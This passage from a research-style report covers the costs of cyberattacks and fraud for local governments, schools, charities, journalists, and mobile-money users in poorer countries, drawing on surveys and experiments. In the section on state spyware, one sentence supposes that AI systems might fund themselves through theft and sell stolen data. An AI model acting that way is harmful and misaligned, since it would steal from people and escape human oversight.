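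Governments' own spending rises by much more than their interest payments do. In the year of a breach, spending was 1.5% to 1.8% higher, or at least $1.5 million on a $100 million budget. The economists attribute this to repairs and lawsuits. Some of the increase could have another cause, since a government expanding its computer systems may both spend more and become easier to attack.

### Which governments can absorb the cost

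Large governments can usually absorb these costs. Hamilton's bill was 2% of a year's budget, which a city can spread over several years without closing its libraries.

This is much less true of small governments. About 1,600 members of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a non-profit that warns American governments about attacks, have annual operating budgets below $25 million. St. Paul's immediate response would have cost any of them at least a tenth of a year's budget. A small town's bill would probably be lower because it has fewer computers to repair. But it would still need outside specialists and would have less choice about what spending to cut.

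As with small firms, the size of a diverted payment depends little on what the victim can afford. A theft of $400,000 would be 0.04% of a city's $1 billion budget but 8% of a town's $5 million budget. To replace the money, the town might have to raise property taxes by more than 8% for a year, because property taxes are only part of its income.

Because known attacks on the smallest governments are rare, the average annual cost per government is probably low. A state government or an insurance pool could spread that cost cheaply, so the places in most danger are small towns with little in reserve and no insurance.

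### Residents who lose a service

An attack may leave some residents without help they need even when their government can easily pay for repairs. In August 2025 ransomware disrupted Nevada's state government for 28 days and affected more than 60 agencies. Governing's *What Do Ransomware Attacks Truly Cost?* (2026) reports that people already enrolled in welfare programmes received their benefits on time, but new applicants for food aid, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and support for crime victims faced delays. Someone who had just lost a job could therefore go without food aid, while most Nevadans noticed little more than a closed vehicle licensing office.

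Local services can take months to recover. St. Paul had restored 75% of its systems by 22 October 2025, almost three months after the attack, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025). The city launched a new system for permits and licences in mid-September. A builder waiting for a permit in August could have lost weeks of work, but that loss would not be counted in the city's $2.5 million.

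Emergency services often continue after an attack, though sometimes with difficulty. In August 2026, an attack on Suisun City, California, forced emergency dispatchers to move and closed public counters for weeks, according to Focal News' *Bay Area Cities Hit by Ransomware as Hackers Target Public Agencies* (2026).

Officials can protect residents from some of the disruption. When ransomware interrupted utility payments in Vicksburg, Mississippi, a city of just over 20,000, the mayor promised that nobody would lose service or pay a late penalty, according to Greig's *Mississippi mayor says ransomware incident led city to shut down systems* (2026). The city then had to wait for the money, but a government can handle late payments more easily than a household can go without running water.

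Officials can do less about stolen records. Berlin refused to pay a ransom of 30 bitcoin, and the attackers published 5.7 terabytes of data, as Stanciuc reports in *Berlin refused the ransom. Rhysida published 5.7TB* (2026). Refusing makes such attacks less profitable, which benefits other cities, but the people named in the files bear the consequences. Local governments may hold records of a tenant's rent arrears or a social worker's notes about a child, and money cannot make these private again once they are published.

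### Schools

British secondary schools are more likely than businesses to notice an attack and to suffer harm from one. For the education part of its breaches survey, DSIT interviewed staff at 273 primary schools, 222 secondary schools and 33 further education colleges, all publicly funded, and at 49 universities.

| In the past 12 months | Primary schools | Secondary schools | Colleges and universities | Businesses |
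|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack | 49% | 73% | 88% of colleges, 98% of universities | 43% |
| Harmful outcome, among those | 13% | 20% | 49% | 19% |
| Ransomware, among those | 0% | 6% | 14% | 3% |

About 15% of all secondary schools suffered a harmful outcome such as lost access to files, compared with 6% of primary schools and 8% of businesses. The ransomware figure for secondary schools is very approximate because it represents only about ten schools in the sample.

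Schools prepare for attacks better than most businesses do. Among secondary schools, 77% had a formal incident response plan, compared with only 25% of businesses, many of which are tiny. A lack of money and time is a more common problem. One primary school employee could not justify replacing old machines that were still upgradable, even though new ones would be more secure. Only 45% of primary schools had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days.

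Among secondary schools that had noticed a breach or attack, 10% reported that students had accessed files or networks without permission, and 2% reported that outsiders had.

American figures look far lower because they count only known data breaches by outsiders, while the British survey counts every attack that staff noticed, even a phishing email that nobody opened. According to the Chicago Fed, about 3% of American school districts had such a breach between 2004 and 2019, or about 0.16% in a typical year. Because the two countries count different things, these figures can't be used to judge whose schools are safer.

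When an attack closes a school, much of the cost falls on families. If a district closes for two days and 1,000 parents each lose $200 a day in wages, they lose a total of $400,000, none of which appears in the district's accounts. Stolen records can also harm children much later. A criminal who opens a credit account in a ten-year-old's name may go undetected until the child first applies for a loan.

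### Federal support for local defence

The US federal government sharply cut its support for local cybersecurity in 2025. In March, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) withdrew $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, and the remaining federal money ended that September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). MS-ISAC, which had been free to its members for more than 20 years, then began charging for membership.

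Membership of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a drop of 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). More than half of the remaining members belong through 15 states that pay for all their local governments. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, ending access for nearly 500 local bodies. Of the 1,592 members with budgets below $25 million, 254 receive free or discounted membership.

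The federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which could have helped with the fees, expired at the same time. It had provided roughly $300 million a year, and states had to direct 80% of that to local services. A bill to renew it advanced in the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate, as Quinlan reports in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (2026). State officials were still asking Congress for the money in November 2026, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

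The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which sets the rules for the grants, at first barred governments with grant money left from spending it on any MS-ISAC services. In mid-2026 it allowed individual services but not membership fees that bundle several together, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). FEMA may have relaxed the rule again. *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, an undated announcement by the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, says that grants can now pay for membership.

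CISA says it has moved to a "new model" of grants, free tools and other direct help, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). However, the main grant programme has expired, and CISA has shrunk considerably.

Protection has probably fallen less than membership has. Some former members had hardly used the services, and Kentucky left because it judged membership was not worth the price. The Center's chief executive says the threat information MS-ISAC collects is as good as before, though he has an interest in reassuring members.

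The effect on the number of successful attacks is still unknown and will be hard to measure, because MS-ISAC's sensors detect some of the attacks researchers would need to count. As towns leave, recorded attacks could fall even if more attacks succeed. But the service cost only about $20 million a year, or $1,100 per member. It would have paid for itself by preventing eight attacks a year that each cost as much as St. Paul's immediate response.

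The Chicago Fed found no drop in breaches after states required governments to notify victims or meet security standards, though these laws may have made breaches less severe. A town with one IT worker may understand what the law requires but lack the staff to comply.

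## What does intrusion cost journalists, civil society groups and small charities?

Most charities that notice an online attack lose little or no money to it. For journalists, activists and exile groups, money is seldom the main loss. A break-in can reveal their sources, frighten colleagues into silence or help a government put someone in prison. Ordinary criminals commit most attacks on charities, while governments and their contractors are the main suspects in many attacks on critics. Researchers can therefore learn little about the size of one danger from evidence about the other.

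### Ordinary crime against charities

In DSIT's survey of 1,085 British charities, 28% had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 43% of businesses. The rate was 22% among low-income charities and 57% among those with an income of at least £500,000. Larger charities, like larger firms, may simply notice more attacks.

The median cost of a charity's worst incident was £0. The 95th percentile was £1,000, a quarter of the 95th percentile for micro and small firms. About 11% of affected charities, or 3% of all charities, suffered a harmful outcome such as stolen money or lost files. Half of these charities put the cost at £150 or less, and a tenth put it at £2,000 or more.

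About 57,000 charities identified an attack, and nearly 3,000 of them lost more than £1,000. A £1,000 loss is 5% of annual income for a charity that raises £20,000 and 0.2% for one that raises £500,000, but DSIT's cost figures combine charities of both sizes, so they cannot show how many could afford the loss.

The share of charities that suffered a ransomware crime rose from under 0.5% to 1% in a year. The increase is statistically significant, but it comes from only about ten charities in the sample. Over the same period, the share of low-income charities that trained staff in cybersecurity fell from 18% to 13%. Among all charities, 38% require a second login check and 35% have some cyber insurance, compared with 47% of businesses in both cases.

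Charities also depend on donors' goodwill. One told DSIT's interviewers that it was "paranoid" about protecting donors' data because most of its income came from individual gifts. If donors stop giving after a breach without saying why, the charity may never connect the lost income with the attack, and so leave it out of its cost estimate.

### When the money was meant for someone else

A diverted payment can take money a charity was about to spend on the people it helps. NBC Washington's *$25,000 Stolen From Virginia Charity in Email Scam* describes an older case at Crossroads Connection, which feeds schoolchildren. One church handled the charity's finances and another was about to take over. Criminals broke into an email account, learned about the handover, and used the account to ask for $25,000. They appeared to copy in David Gifford of the charity, but had added a letter to his address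 so that he never saw the message.

Assuming a weekend's food for one child costs $8, the stolen money would have bought about 3,100 weekends of food. Whether any child went hungry would depend on how quickly the charity could replace the money.

*Accounts deceivable* (Suderman, 2022) reports that criminals hijacked the email account of a San Francisco nonprofit's bookkeeper, joined a long email conversation, changed the bank details for a grant and took $650,000. Either the nonprofit had to replace the money or the grant's recipient had to go without. The FBI told Sherry Williams, a director of the nonprofit, that local federal prosecutors would not take the case. Williams flew to Texas, where the money had first arrived, and found that it was gone. A former FBI analyst told Suderman that some prosecutors declined such cases unless the thieves had taken several million dollars. A threshold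 that high would exclude almost every theft from a small charity, even one that took its whole budget.

Some nonprofits get their money back. The law firm Dinsmore reports that it helped a housing charity in Kentucky recover nearly $300,000. The charity was running a multi-million-dollar building project and already had a lawyer, which many small charities do not have.

Ransomware can hurt a charity's clients even if the charity pays nothing. Stéphane Duguin told Xarxanet, a Catalan news service for nonprofits, that in 2024 attackers demanded $300,000 from an aid group that provides clean water, and that the attack delayed people's access to sanitation. Duguin heads Protect.ngo, formerly the CyberPeace Institute, which gives nonprofits free security help.

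### Targeted attacks on critics

Attackers who want information choose their victims more carefully than most thieves do. In Serbia, they have used spyware against at least 14 people connected to the student protest movement and opposition politics since early 2026, according to The Cyber Express' *Pegasus, New NoviSpy Variant Found on Serbian Students and Opposition Figures*. The Belgrade-based SHARE Foundation documented the cases, and Amnesty International's Security Lab and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab independently confirmed the forensic analysis. Citizen Lab also found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of the students. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator access to almost everything on a phone.

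The most advanced spyware can infect a device without any mistake by the victim. Citizen Lab found spyware at the broadcaster Al Jazeera that had arrived through online advertisements without anyone clicking on them. The attackers targeted at least 45 of the broadcaster's devices in 2024 and 2025, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

Other attackers rely on deception. *Espionage for repression* (2026), by the digital rights organisation Access Now, examines attempts in 2023 and 2024 to break into the accounts of Mostafa Al-A'sar and Ahmed Eltantawy, two Egyptian critics of the government and both former political prisoners. Al-A'sar told CyberScoop that he received a suspicious link from someone he had been discussing a job with. Lookout, a security company that worked with Access Now, concluded that the attackers were probably hackers for hire with ties to Asia. Access Now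 could not say with confidence which government, if any, had hired them.

In 2025 attackers sent members of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation, a tampered版 copy of a Uyghur-language text editor that the members already trusted. Whoever planned the attack knew the community well, though the technique was not especially advanced.

These cases show that such attacks happen but not how often. Investigators can usually confirm an infection only if the victim suspects something, knows whom to ask and hands over the device, so a local reporter who has never heard of Citizen Lab is unlikely to appear in its findings.

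### What Cloudflare's data can show

Cloudflare, an American company that filters web traffic, protects more than 3,400 websites in 120 countries for free through its Project Galileo. Cloudflare (2026) analysed 2,801 of them over the year to January 2026 and counted 38.5 billion malicious requests. About 82% were part of attacks that flood a website with traffic until it slows down or fails. These attacks can cut a news outlet off from its readers, but they are not intrusions because nobody breaks in.

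Attackers also probed these websites for security flaws at more than seven times the rate for Cloudflare's other customers. Media organisations were 23% of the group but received 40% of the probes. Nearly 5% of requests to exiled journalists' websites were malicious, almost four times the rate for journalism organisations overall. In 2025, floods of traffic hit *The Moscow Times*, which moved to Amsterdam after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Cuban outlet elTOQUE.

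The sample is self-selected. Groups have to apply to Project Galileo, and one of 59 partner organisations reviews each application, according to Woolbright, Funk and Bennett in *Celebrating 12 years of Project Galileo*. A group that has just suffered an attack, or expects one, has more reason to apply. The sevenfold difference may therefore be far larger than the difference between a typical charity and a typical business.

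A few attacks also account for much of the total, just as a few victims account for much of the money lost to fraud. Floods against an Indonesian humanitarian group, a global environmental organisation and Tech4Peace, an Iraqi digital rights group, produced about 14.5 billion requests, or 46% of flood traffic. Cloudflare blocked 108.9 billion threats in an earlier 11-month period, according to its *Celebrating 11 years of Project Galileo's global impact*. The later total is 65% lower, but a few huge attacks or a change in method could explain the fall, so it doesn't show that protected groups became safer.

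Duration is a better measure of disruption than the number of requests. About three-quarters of comparable floods across all of Cloudflare's customers ended within ten minutes, but nearly all the largest ones against civil society lasted longer. One against the Refugee Council, a British charity, continued on and off for more than seven days. Cloudflare blocked the traffic it counted, so its figures show what attackers attempted, not the damage done.

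### Sources, staff and silence

A journalist's phone contains other people's private information. If spyware infected 14 phones, each holding private messages from 200 different people, the attackers could read messages from 2,800 people, most of whom would never know. An exile group's contacts may include relatives who still live under the government the group criticises. Cloudflare reports that editors at *China Digital Times*, a news site based in the United States, could face arrest when travelling to China if their identities became known.

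Sources may stop talking to journalists even when they have no proof that anyone is listening. If a government official would go to prison for five years if caught talking to a reporter, a 2% chance of exposure equals an average of about five weeks in prison, and the official may gain nothing from the conversation. In Kashmir Times' *'Who the Hell Wants to Talk to Me After This'*, one journalist asked who would want to talk to them after a Pegasus attack. Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026) likewise reports that fear of surveillance weakens exiled journalists' ties with sources at home. Loss figures cannot include this harm because nobody knows which stories the sources would have told.

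*Pushed into the Shadows* (2026) is the largest recent study of such chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful activities because they fear being watched. The UN special rapporteur Gina Romero and two academics, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, wrote it using testimony from 152 activists, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. Romero's accompanying UN report uses evidence from 84 countries, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *AI-powered surveillance of activists undermines fundamental freedoms*. In *Digital surveillance is breaking activist mental health*, Romero (2026) describes a "profound crisis" of psychological trauma among activists.

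Testimony is good evidence of how surveillance changes people's behaviour, but it cannot show how many people have changed theirs. Those who felt most threatened may have been the most willing to speak or the most afraid to. Like the police survey of fraud victims, the study has no comparison group.

The UN study is also limited here because it covers digital surveillance in general. An activist may stop attending meetings because of street cameras, a law that lets police collect phone records, or a friend's hacked phone. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, shows how hard these causes are to separate. Many defectors had lived with neighbourhood informers before they left home, and in China real-name registration limited the services they could use without legal identity papers. Attackers also aimed phone spyware at their community,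 but the defectors would have had reasons for caution without it.

There is less evidence on staff who leave. Duguin told Xarxanet that online attacks and harassment cause burnout and trauma among nonprofit workers, but he gave no figure for resignations, and his organisation campaigns on the issue. Lost time is easier to see. Freedom House reports that digital threats force small newsrooms to keep reassessing their safety measures. A five-person newsroom in which one employee spends a day a week on security loses 4% of its working time, even if nothing is stolen.

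### State spyware and ordinary crime

State spyware is arguably a separate problem from endemic crime. A government that hacks a dissident wants information or silence, and would not stop if fraud became unprofitable. Police can investigate a gang that robs a charity, but they may side with the attackers when the victim is a protester. Better fraud policing would not have protected activists in Jordan, for example. In January 2026 Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* series reported that the country's security services had used phone-extraction tools on activists' devices.

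The objection is strongest for spyware like Pegasus. Its methods are expensive, and ordinary criminals seldom need them to steal from a charity. The number of infected journalists therefore doesn't show how much danger ordinary charities face, and it would be equally wrong to judge the danger to an exiled editor from a median charity loss of £0.

Thieves and spies overlap much more in their use of cheaper methods. A message from a trusted contact that leads to a false login page works equally well for a thief who wants to redirect a grant and a spy who wants a list of sources. Access Now describes targeted phishing as often a cheaper alternative or an addition to spyware. Evidence about how such messages deceive people, or how well a second login check stops the attack, can therefore apply to both kinds of attacker, but each kind needs separate evidence on how often it attacks, whom it chooses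 and what it does afterwards.

The use of private contractors also makes it harder to separate state attacks from crime for profit. Citizen Lab and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found two groups aligned with China that targeted and impersonated journalists, and Citizen Lab sees this as a sign of a shift towards attacks by private contractors. Criminals or AI systems that funded themselves through theft would have no reason of their own to silence a journalist, but they could sell a stolen mailbox to someone who had one.

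The harm from exposed records also depends little on why someone took them. If a criminal steals a refugee charity's files for ransom and publishes them when the charity refuses to pay, a hostile government can read the addresses as easily as if its own agents had broken in. This is the main way ordinary crime could cause the kind of harm found in the spyware cases, although the studies above do not show how often it does.

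### Free protection and its limits

Several organisations defend such groups at no charge. Project Galileo and Google's Project Shield help keep websites online during floods of malicious traffic. Access Now runs a helpline for activists and journalists. Protect.ngo matches nonprofits with volunteers who can assess their security or help them recover from an attack. Duguin says more than 1,800 volunteers have helped over 700 nonprofits worldwide, and values the work they did in 2025 at $9.5 million.

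These programmes cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, but they reach few of the organisations that need help. Seven hundred nonprofits is about 1% of the number of British charities that identify an attack in a year. Protect.ngo offers support in 38 languages, but every language except English has fewer than 80 active volunteers. A volunteer can set up a second login check for a small charity but cannot replace a stolen grant, and filtering a website's traffic does not help a reporter whose phone has spyware on it.

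Paid support has also become harder to find. Article 19's *Targeted* (2026), based on 64 interviews and an analysis of affected programmes, concludes that the American foreign aid cuts of early 2025 weakened the protection of journalists and human rights defenders. Cloudflare reports that in a 2025 survey by NetHope, a network of aid groups, fewer than a third of nonprofits considered their cybersecurity budgets adequate.

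## How do fraud and intrusion fall on low- and middle-income countries?

A typical fraud in Uganda costs the victim about $22, or 23% of the median household's monthly income. Thefts from people in poorer countries are usually small because there is little to take, but the victims have smaller savings and are unlikely to get the money back. It is much less clear whether poorer countries lose a larger share of their national income than rich ones. Most of the good evidence concerns mobile money, which people keep in accounts tied to a phone number and use through local agents.

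### How mobile money works

To put money into a mobile money account, a customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who transfers the same amount from the agent's own electronic balance. The customer can then send it to another phone number by choosing options from a menu and entering a PIN. The recipient can exchange it for cash with another agent. This works on a basic phone, so mobile money reaches villages that have never had a bank. But payments arrive within seconds, and once a criminal has withdrawn the money as cash, the provider can no longer freeze it.

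In the "sent by mistake" fraud, the criminal sends a text message that looks like notice of an incoming payment, then phones to say the money went to the wrong number. A victim who "returns" the money without checking their balance is sending their own. Requests to reverse a payment were the most common type of attempted fraud in both *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) and *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025*, by the same researchers, two surveys for the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA). The story is easy to believe because real mistakes are common. In Kenya, 80% of people who used payment services had at some time sent money to a wrong number.

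Other criminals pose as an agent or the provider's staff, claim there is a problem with the account, and ask for the PIN. Some persuade the phone company, or bribe one of its employees, to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, and then receive the victim's calls and security codes. In the Ugandan survey, 36% of people used a SIM card registered in someone else's name, which could make it harder for them to prove that a hijacked number was theirs.

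### Agents who overcharge

Overcharging by mobile money agents is online fraud only in a loose sense, because the agent deceives the customer face to face, but researchers have measured it more carefully than any other abuse of mobile money. For *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2023), trained local people made ordinary transactions with agents in 130 localities in eastern Ghana and compared the charges with the official fees. Agents overcharged on 22% of 663 transactions, by an average of 82% of the official fee.

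Annan also surveyed customers, found that 59% believed agents had overcharged them, and concluded that customers underestimated agents' honesty. But the 59% is a share of customers and the 22% overcharging rate is a share of transactions, so the two are not directly comparable. If agents overcharge on 22% of transactions, a customer who makes four transactions has a 63% chance of being overcharged at least once.

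Annan then randomly assigned the localities to four groups. Customers in the first group learned the official fees, those in the second got a free phone number for reporting agents, those in the third got both, and those in the fourth got neither. Agents knew what their customers had been told. Overcharging fell by 21 percentage points, or 72%, a result that also appears in the version published in 2025. Customers used mobile money more and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to save with it. They were also 6.8 points less likely to suffer a financial shock they could not cover, but Annan detected no effect on poverty.

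Because recipients were chosen at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the information helped. Some of the benefit may have come from customers understanding the service better, not only from agents behaving more honestly.

Competition also reduced overcharging. In *Randomized Entry* (Annan, 2025), agents in a different set of 136 Ghanaian localities overcharged on more than 30% of transactions. The dominant provider had stopped appointing new agents, but for the experiment it allowed one or three more in each randomly chosen locality. Overcharging there fell by half, partly because the existing agents became more honest.

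The burden may fall more heavily on women. *Gender and Financial Misconduct* (Annan, 2021) matched customers and agents at random and found that women were almost twice as likely as men to suffer misconduct.

Ghana's rates are higher than those in some other countries. In the Ugandan survey, 8% of people said they had paid an extra fee in their last transaction with an agent, and in Kenya the figure was 0%.

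### How many people lose money

Estimates of how many people lose money to fraud vary widely, even within a region. *Findex 2025*, by CGAP, a financial inclusion research group housed at the World Bank, reports that nearly 30% of phone owners in Sub-Saharan Africa had encountered a scam but only 2% had lost money to one in the past year. These figures come from the World Bank's Global Findex, a survey of adults around the world. Surveys of people who use digital financial services, such as mobile money and mobile banking, usually give much higher figures.

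| Survey | People interviewed | Targeted in the past year | Lost money in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 2025 | 1,043 users, nationally representative | 84% | 15% |
| Kenya, 2025 | 1,000 users, in markets | 70% | 14% |
| Uganda, 2025 | 1,001 users, in markets | 61% | 9% |
| Peru, 2025 | 1,007 users, nationally representative | 47% | 10% |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 3,780 users, in markets | 23% | 1% |

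The figures for Rwanda and Peru are from *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance* (Chang, Duflos and Chalwe-Mulenga, 2026), and those for Nigeria are from *Consumer Protection in Digital Financial Services* (Mwesigwa, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025).

IPA's interviewers approached people in markets, and half of the Kenyan and Ugandan samples lived in cities, compared with only 25% of Kenyan users and 19% of Ugandan users nationally. City dwellers in both surveys were more likely to have been defrauded, so the samples probably overstate the national rates. But oversampling cities cannot explain the high rate also found in Rwanda, where the survey was nationally representative.

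The questions probably explain part of the gap. The Findex question, as MyJoyOnline describes it, is whether people who encountered a scam sent the scammer money, so it may miss someone whose account a thief emptied with a stolen PIN. Findex also covers phone owners who have no account to lose money from. Its regional averages hide large differences between countries. In Ghana, nearly 8% of phone users had sent money to a scammer, about four times the regional figure.

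Nigeria's 1% is surprisingly low, given how similar the survey was to those in Kenya and Uganda. About another 5% of Nigerian respondents had lost money in transactions that went wrong, and some of them may not have known whether the cause was fraud or a fault.

### Small thefts and small incomes

The median victim lost $22 in Uganda and $19 in Kenya the last time someone defrauded them. In the FTC's 2017 survey of Americans, the median loss was $100, about 2% of the median household's monthly income. The median Ugandan loss was less than a quarter of the American loss in dollars but took more than ten times the share of a month's income.

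Average losses are higher than median losses in these countries too. The average loss in the Ugandan sample was $5.54, including people who lost nothing. Since 9% had lost money, that is about $62 per victim. The equivalent figure for Kenya is about $65. The average loss per Ugandan victim was more than the $52 that about half of the Ugandans said they would struggle to raise within a month in an emergency. In Kenya, 81% said the same of $100.

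A victim who cannot cover a loss may borrow. In Uganda, mobile money operators supplied half of all loans, and 31% of mobile borrowers surveyed had cut spending on food to repay debt. The survey does not show how many of them had been defrauded. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cyber Resilience Must Focus on Marginalized Individuals, Not Just Institutions* (2023) argues more generally that vulnerable people bear a small fraction of all losses, but that losing even a day's wages matters to someone who lives from day to day.

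### What victims do afterwards

Most victims keep using their accounts. In Uganda, 10% of victims reduced their use of all digital financial services, 9% left the provider, and 7% stopped using that type of service. In Kenya, the figures were 8%, 6% and 3%. Around 90% of victims in each country said they had become more cautious.

These percentages probably understate how many victims stop using such services, because IPA interviewed only people who had used one in the past 12 months. Someone who lost money two years ago and went back to cash would not be in the sample. But some people who stopped may never have been defrauded.

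In a survey in Peru, 11% of digital finance users who had met any of several problems, including fraud, network failures and unclear prices, stopped using digital finance altogether. CGAP's *Fraud in Digital Finance* describes the 11% as a share of users who experienced fraud, but Chang and colleagues' fuller account of the same survey shows that it includes people who met the other problems, so it cannot be attributed to fraud alone.

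Giving up mobile money can do more harm than the original theft. A customer who returns to cash has to carry it, and relatives in another town can no longer send help within minutes. Annan's first experiment suggests that the benefits of mobile money are real, because people who used it more after agents became more honest also coped better with emergencies.

Few victims get their money back. In Uganda, 27% of people who had lost money to fraud, unclear fees or poor service sought redress, and about 20% of those trying to recover lost funds got at least some back. This implies that roughly one in 20 recovered anything. In Kenya, the equivalent figure is nearly one in five.

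Complaining also costs money. Nigerians with a complaint that involved both a loss and an expense lost an average of $7.40 and spent $1.30 on airtime, travel and similar costs to resolve it, or 18% of the loss. Many sensible people would not bother, especially as only a third of Nigerian complaints about lost money ended in a resolution. (Rich countries also differ widely in their refund rules.)

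### Ranking countries by loss

International survey rankings look alarming for some middle-income countries. The credit-reporting company TransUnion found that Indian victims of digital fraud lost an average of $2,265 in a year, 36% more than the global average, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Indian consumer lose more money to digital fraud than global average* (2026). India's annual national income per person is around $2,700, so if the respondents had been typical Indians, the average victim would have lost about ten months' income.

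The respondents were probably much richer than typical Indians. Surveys like this usually recruit from online panels, which reach people with good internet connections and time to fill in questionnaires. A few very large losses could also have raised the average.

Two surveys give very different rates of attempted fraud in the Philippines. In TransUnion's survey, more than 70% of Filipinos said that fraudsters had targeted them, and the median victim lost $850, according to BusinessWorld's *More than 70% Filipinos hit by fraud attempts in 2025* (2026). Innovations for Poverty Action's *Philippines 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) found that only 18% had been targeted in the past year, though 8% had lost money. TransUnion surveyed 12,730 people in 18 countries and regions, or about 700 in each. At the global average rate of 10%, each sample would include about 70 victims,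 too few to rank losses reliably.

Estimates of global losses are no more reliable. Women's World Banking's *Socially Engineered Financial Fraud and Scams* (2026) cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that consumers lost $1.03 trillion to scams in 2024. CGAP cites an industry estimate of $62 billion for 2025, about a seventeenth as much.

A better comparison divides each country's estimated losses by its national income. For Uganda and Kenya, Blackmon and colleagues multiplied the mean loss in their sample by the number of people who use digital financial services:

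- Uganda: $5.54 × 19.1 million users ≈ $106 million
- Kenya: $9.08 × 30.8 million users ≈ $280 million

The next table sets these beside estimates for two rich countries from earlier sections. The percentages are approximate.

| Country and method | Losses by individuals in a year | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, IPA survey (2025) | $106 million | 0.2% |
| Kenya, IPA survey (2025) | $280 million | 0.25% |
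| England and Wales, mainly survey data (2023–24) | £3.2 billion | 0.13% |
| United States, Morgan's survey (2017) | $3.4 billion | 0.02% |
| United States, FTC's adjusted losses (2024) | $31 billion to $196 billion | 0.1% to 0.7% |

The data do not support a confident ranking of Kenya, Uganda and the United States by the share of national income lost to fraud. Kenya and Uganda appear to lose more than ten times the American share if the American figure comes from Morgan's survey, but they could lose less than half the American share if it comes from the FTC's high estimate. Morgan's survey is older and probably missed most of the very large losses. The African estimates rest on about 90 victims in Uganda and 140 in Kenya, overrepresent cities, and leave out fraud that did not involve digital financial services.

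Trends are also easy to misread when a currency is losing value. Crump's *Fraud follows fintech* reports that Nigerian financial institutions lost 52.26 billion naira to fraud in 2024, compared with 11.6 billion in 2020. Losses rose 4.5-fold in naira, but both amounts were worth a little over $30 million at the exchange rates of their time. Consumer prices in Nigeria more than doubled over those four years, so the losses roughly doubled in local purchasing power. These figures exclude most of what customers themselves lost.

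### Does poverty reduce exposure?

Many online criminals cannot reach people without phones or accounts. The World Bank's *The Global Findex 2025* reports that about 1.3 billion adults have no financial account. Nearly 900 million of them have a phone, which leaves around 400 million with neither. The report also finds that poorer adults are less likely to own a phone, especially a smartphone.

This protection is shrinking. The share of adults worldwide with an account rose from 74% in 2021 to 79% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Smartphone growth fuels global expansion of digital finance* (2025). New users tend to have weaker security. In the Ugandan survey, almost 40% of respondents had no PIN or password on their phone, and those who were poorer, older or rural were the least likely to have one.

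Among people who already use digital finance, poverty protects less consistently against fraud attempts. In Uganda, better-off and better-educated people were more likely to report an attempted fraud. In Kenya, neither poverty nor education made a clear difference. In Nigeria, both poorer people and highly educated people reported more attempts. Some of these differences may reflect who recognises a scam, since people can report only the attempts they notice.

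Small balances limit losses more reliably, because a thief cannot take more than an account holds. Most Nigerians who had lost money in the past year lost $25 or less, and 6% lost $100 or more. In the United States, by contrast, losses of at least $10,000 make up most of the reported total.

On this evidence, a typical theft does more damage to a poor person's finances, but huge individual losses are less likely in a country where most accounts are small. These effects work against each other, which is one reason losses can look similar across countries as a share of national income while victims' experiences differ so much.

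### Police and other responders

Police in many poorer countries struggle to investigate online crime. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Policy Model on Consumer Protection for Digital Financial Services in Africa* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the mobile money providers sampled for one study considered law enforcement ineffective against mobile money fraud. Providers have a reason to blame the police for losses on their own networks, but small thefts are hard to investigate anywhere. Tracing a $22 payment through several phone numbers may cost far more than $22, and even American prosecutors have declined cases involving thefts of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

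The Alliance also says that cyberattacks cost Africa more than $3 billion between 2019 and 2025 and make up over 30% of reported crime in West and East Africa. Spread over those years, $3 billion is about $430 million to $500 million a year for the whole continent, while the IPA estimates for Kenya and Uganda alone total $386 million. The continental figure more likely omits most fraud against individuals than the IPA estimates are far too high.

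Chang and colleagues call the resources available to poorer countries "grossly insufficient" to protect consumers from fraud. Many defences now depend on artificial intelligence and staff who can run it. Responsibility is also divided, because a scam can begin on social media, continue by phone and end in a mobile money account, and a different regulator oversees each.

Some middle-income countries have built faster systems for responding to fraud. In 2022 Malaysia opened a National Scam Response Centre, which brings together police, the central bank and the telecoms regulator. Victims call a three-digit number, and staff try to trace and freeze the money before criminals withdraw it. Since 2023 Brazil's central bank has required financial companies to share data on fraud within 24 hours of detecting it. A poorer country could copy both ideas, but a hotline saves little money unless someone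 can freeze an account within minutes.

### Costa Rica's ransomware emergency

A shortage of responders matters most when an attack disables a national government. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti broke into Costa Rica's Ministry of Finance, copied its files and disrupted the country's tax and customs systems. It demanded $10 million and later $20 million. Costa Rica, then an upper-middle-income country, had about 5.2 million people, so the larger demand came to about $4 per resident. By comparison, criminals demanded a ransom of about C$32 per resident from the Canadian city of Hamilton.

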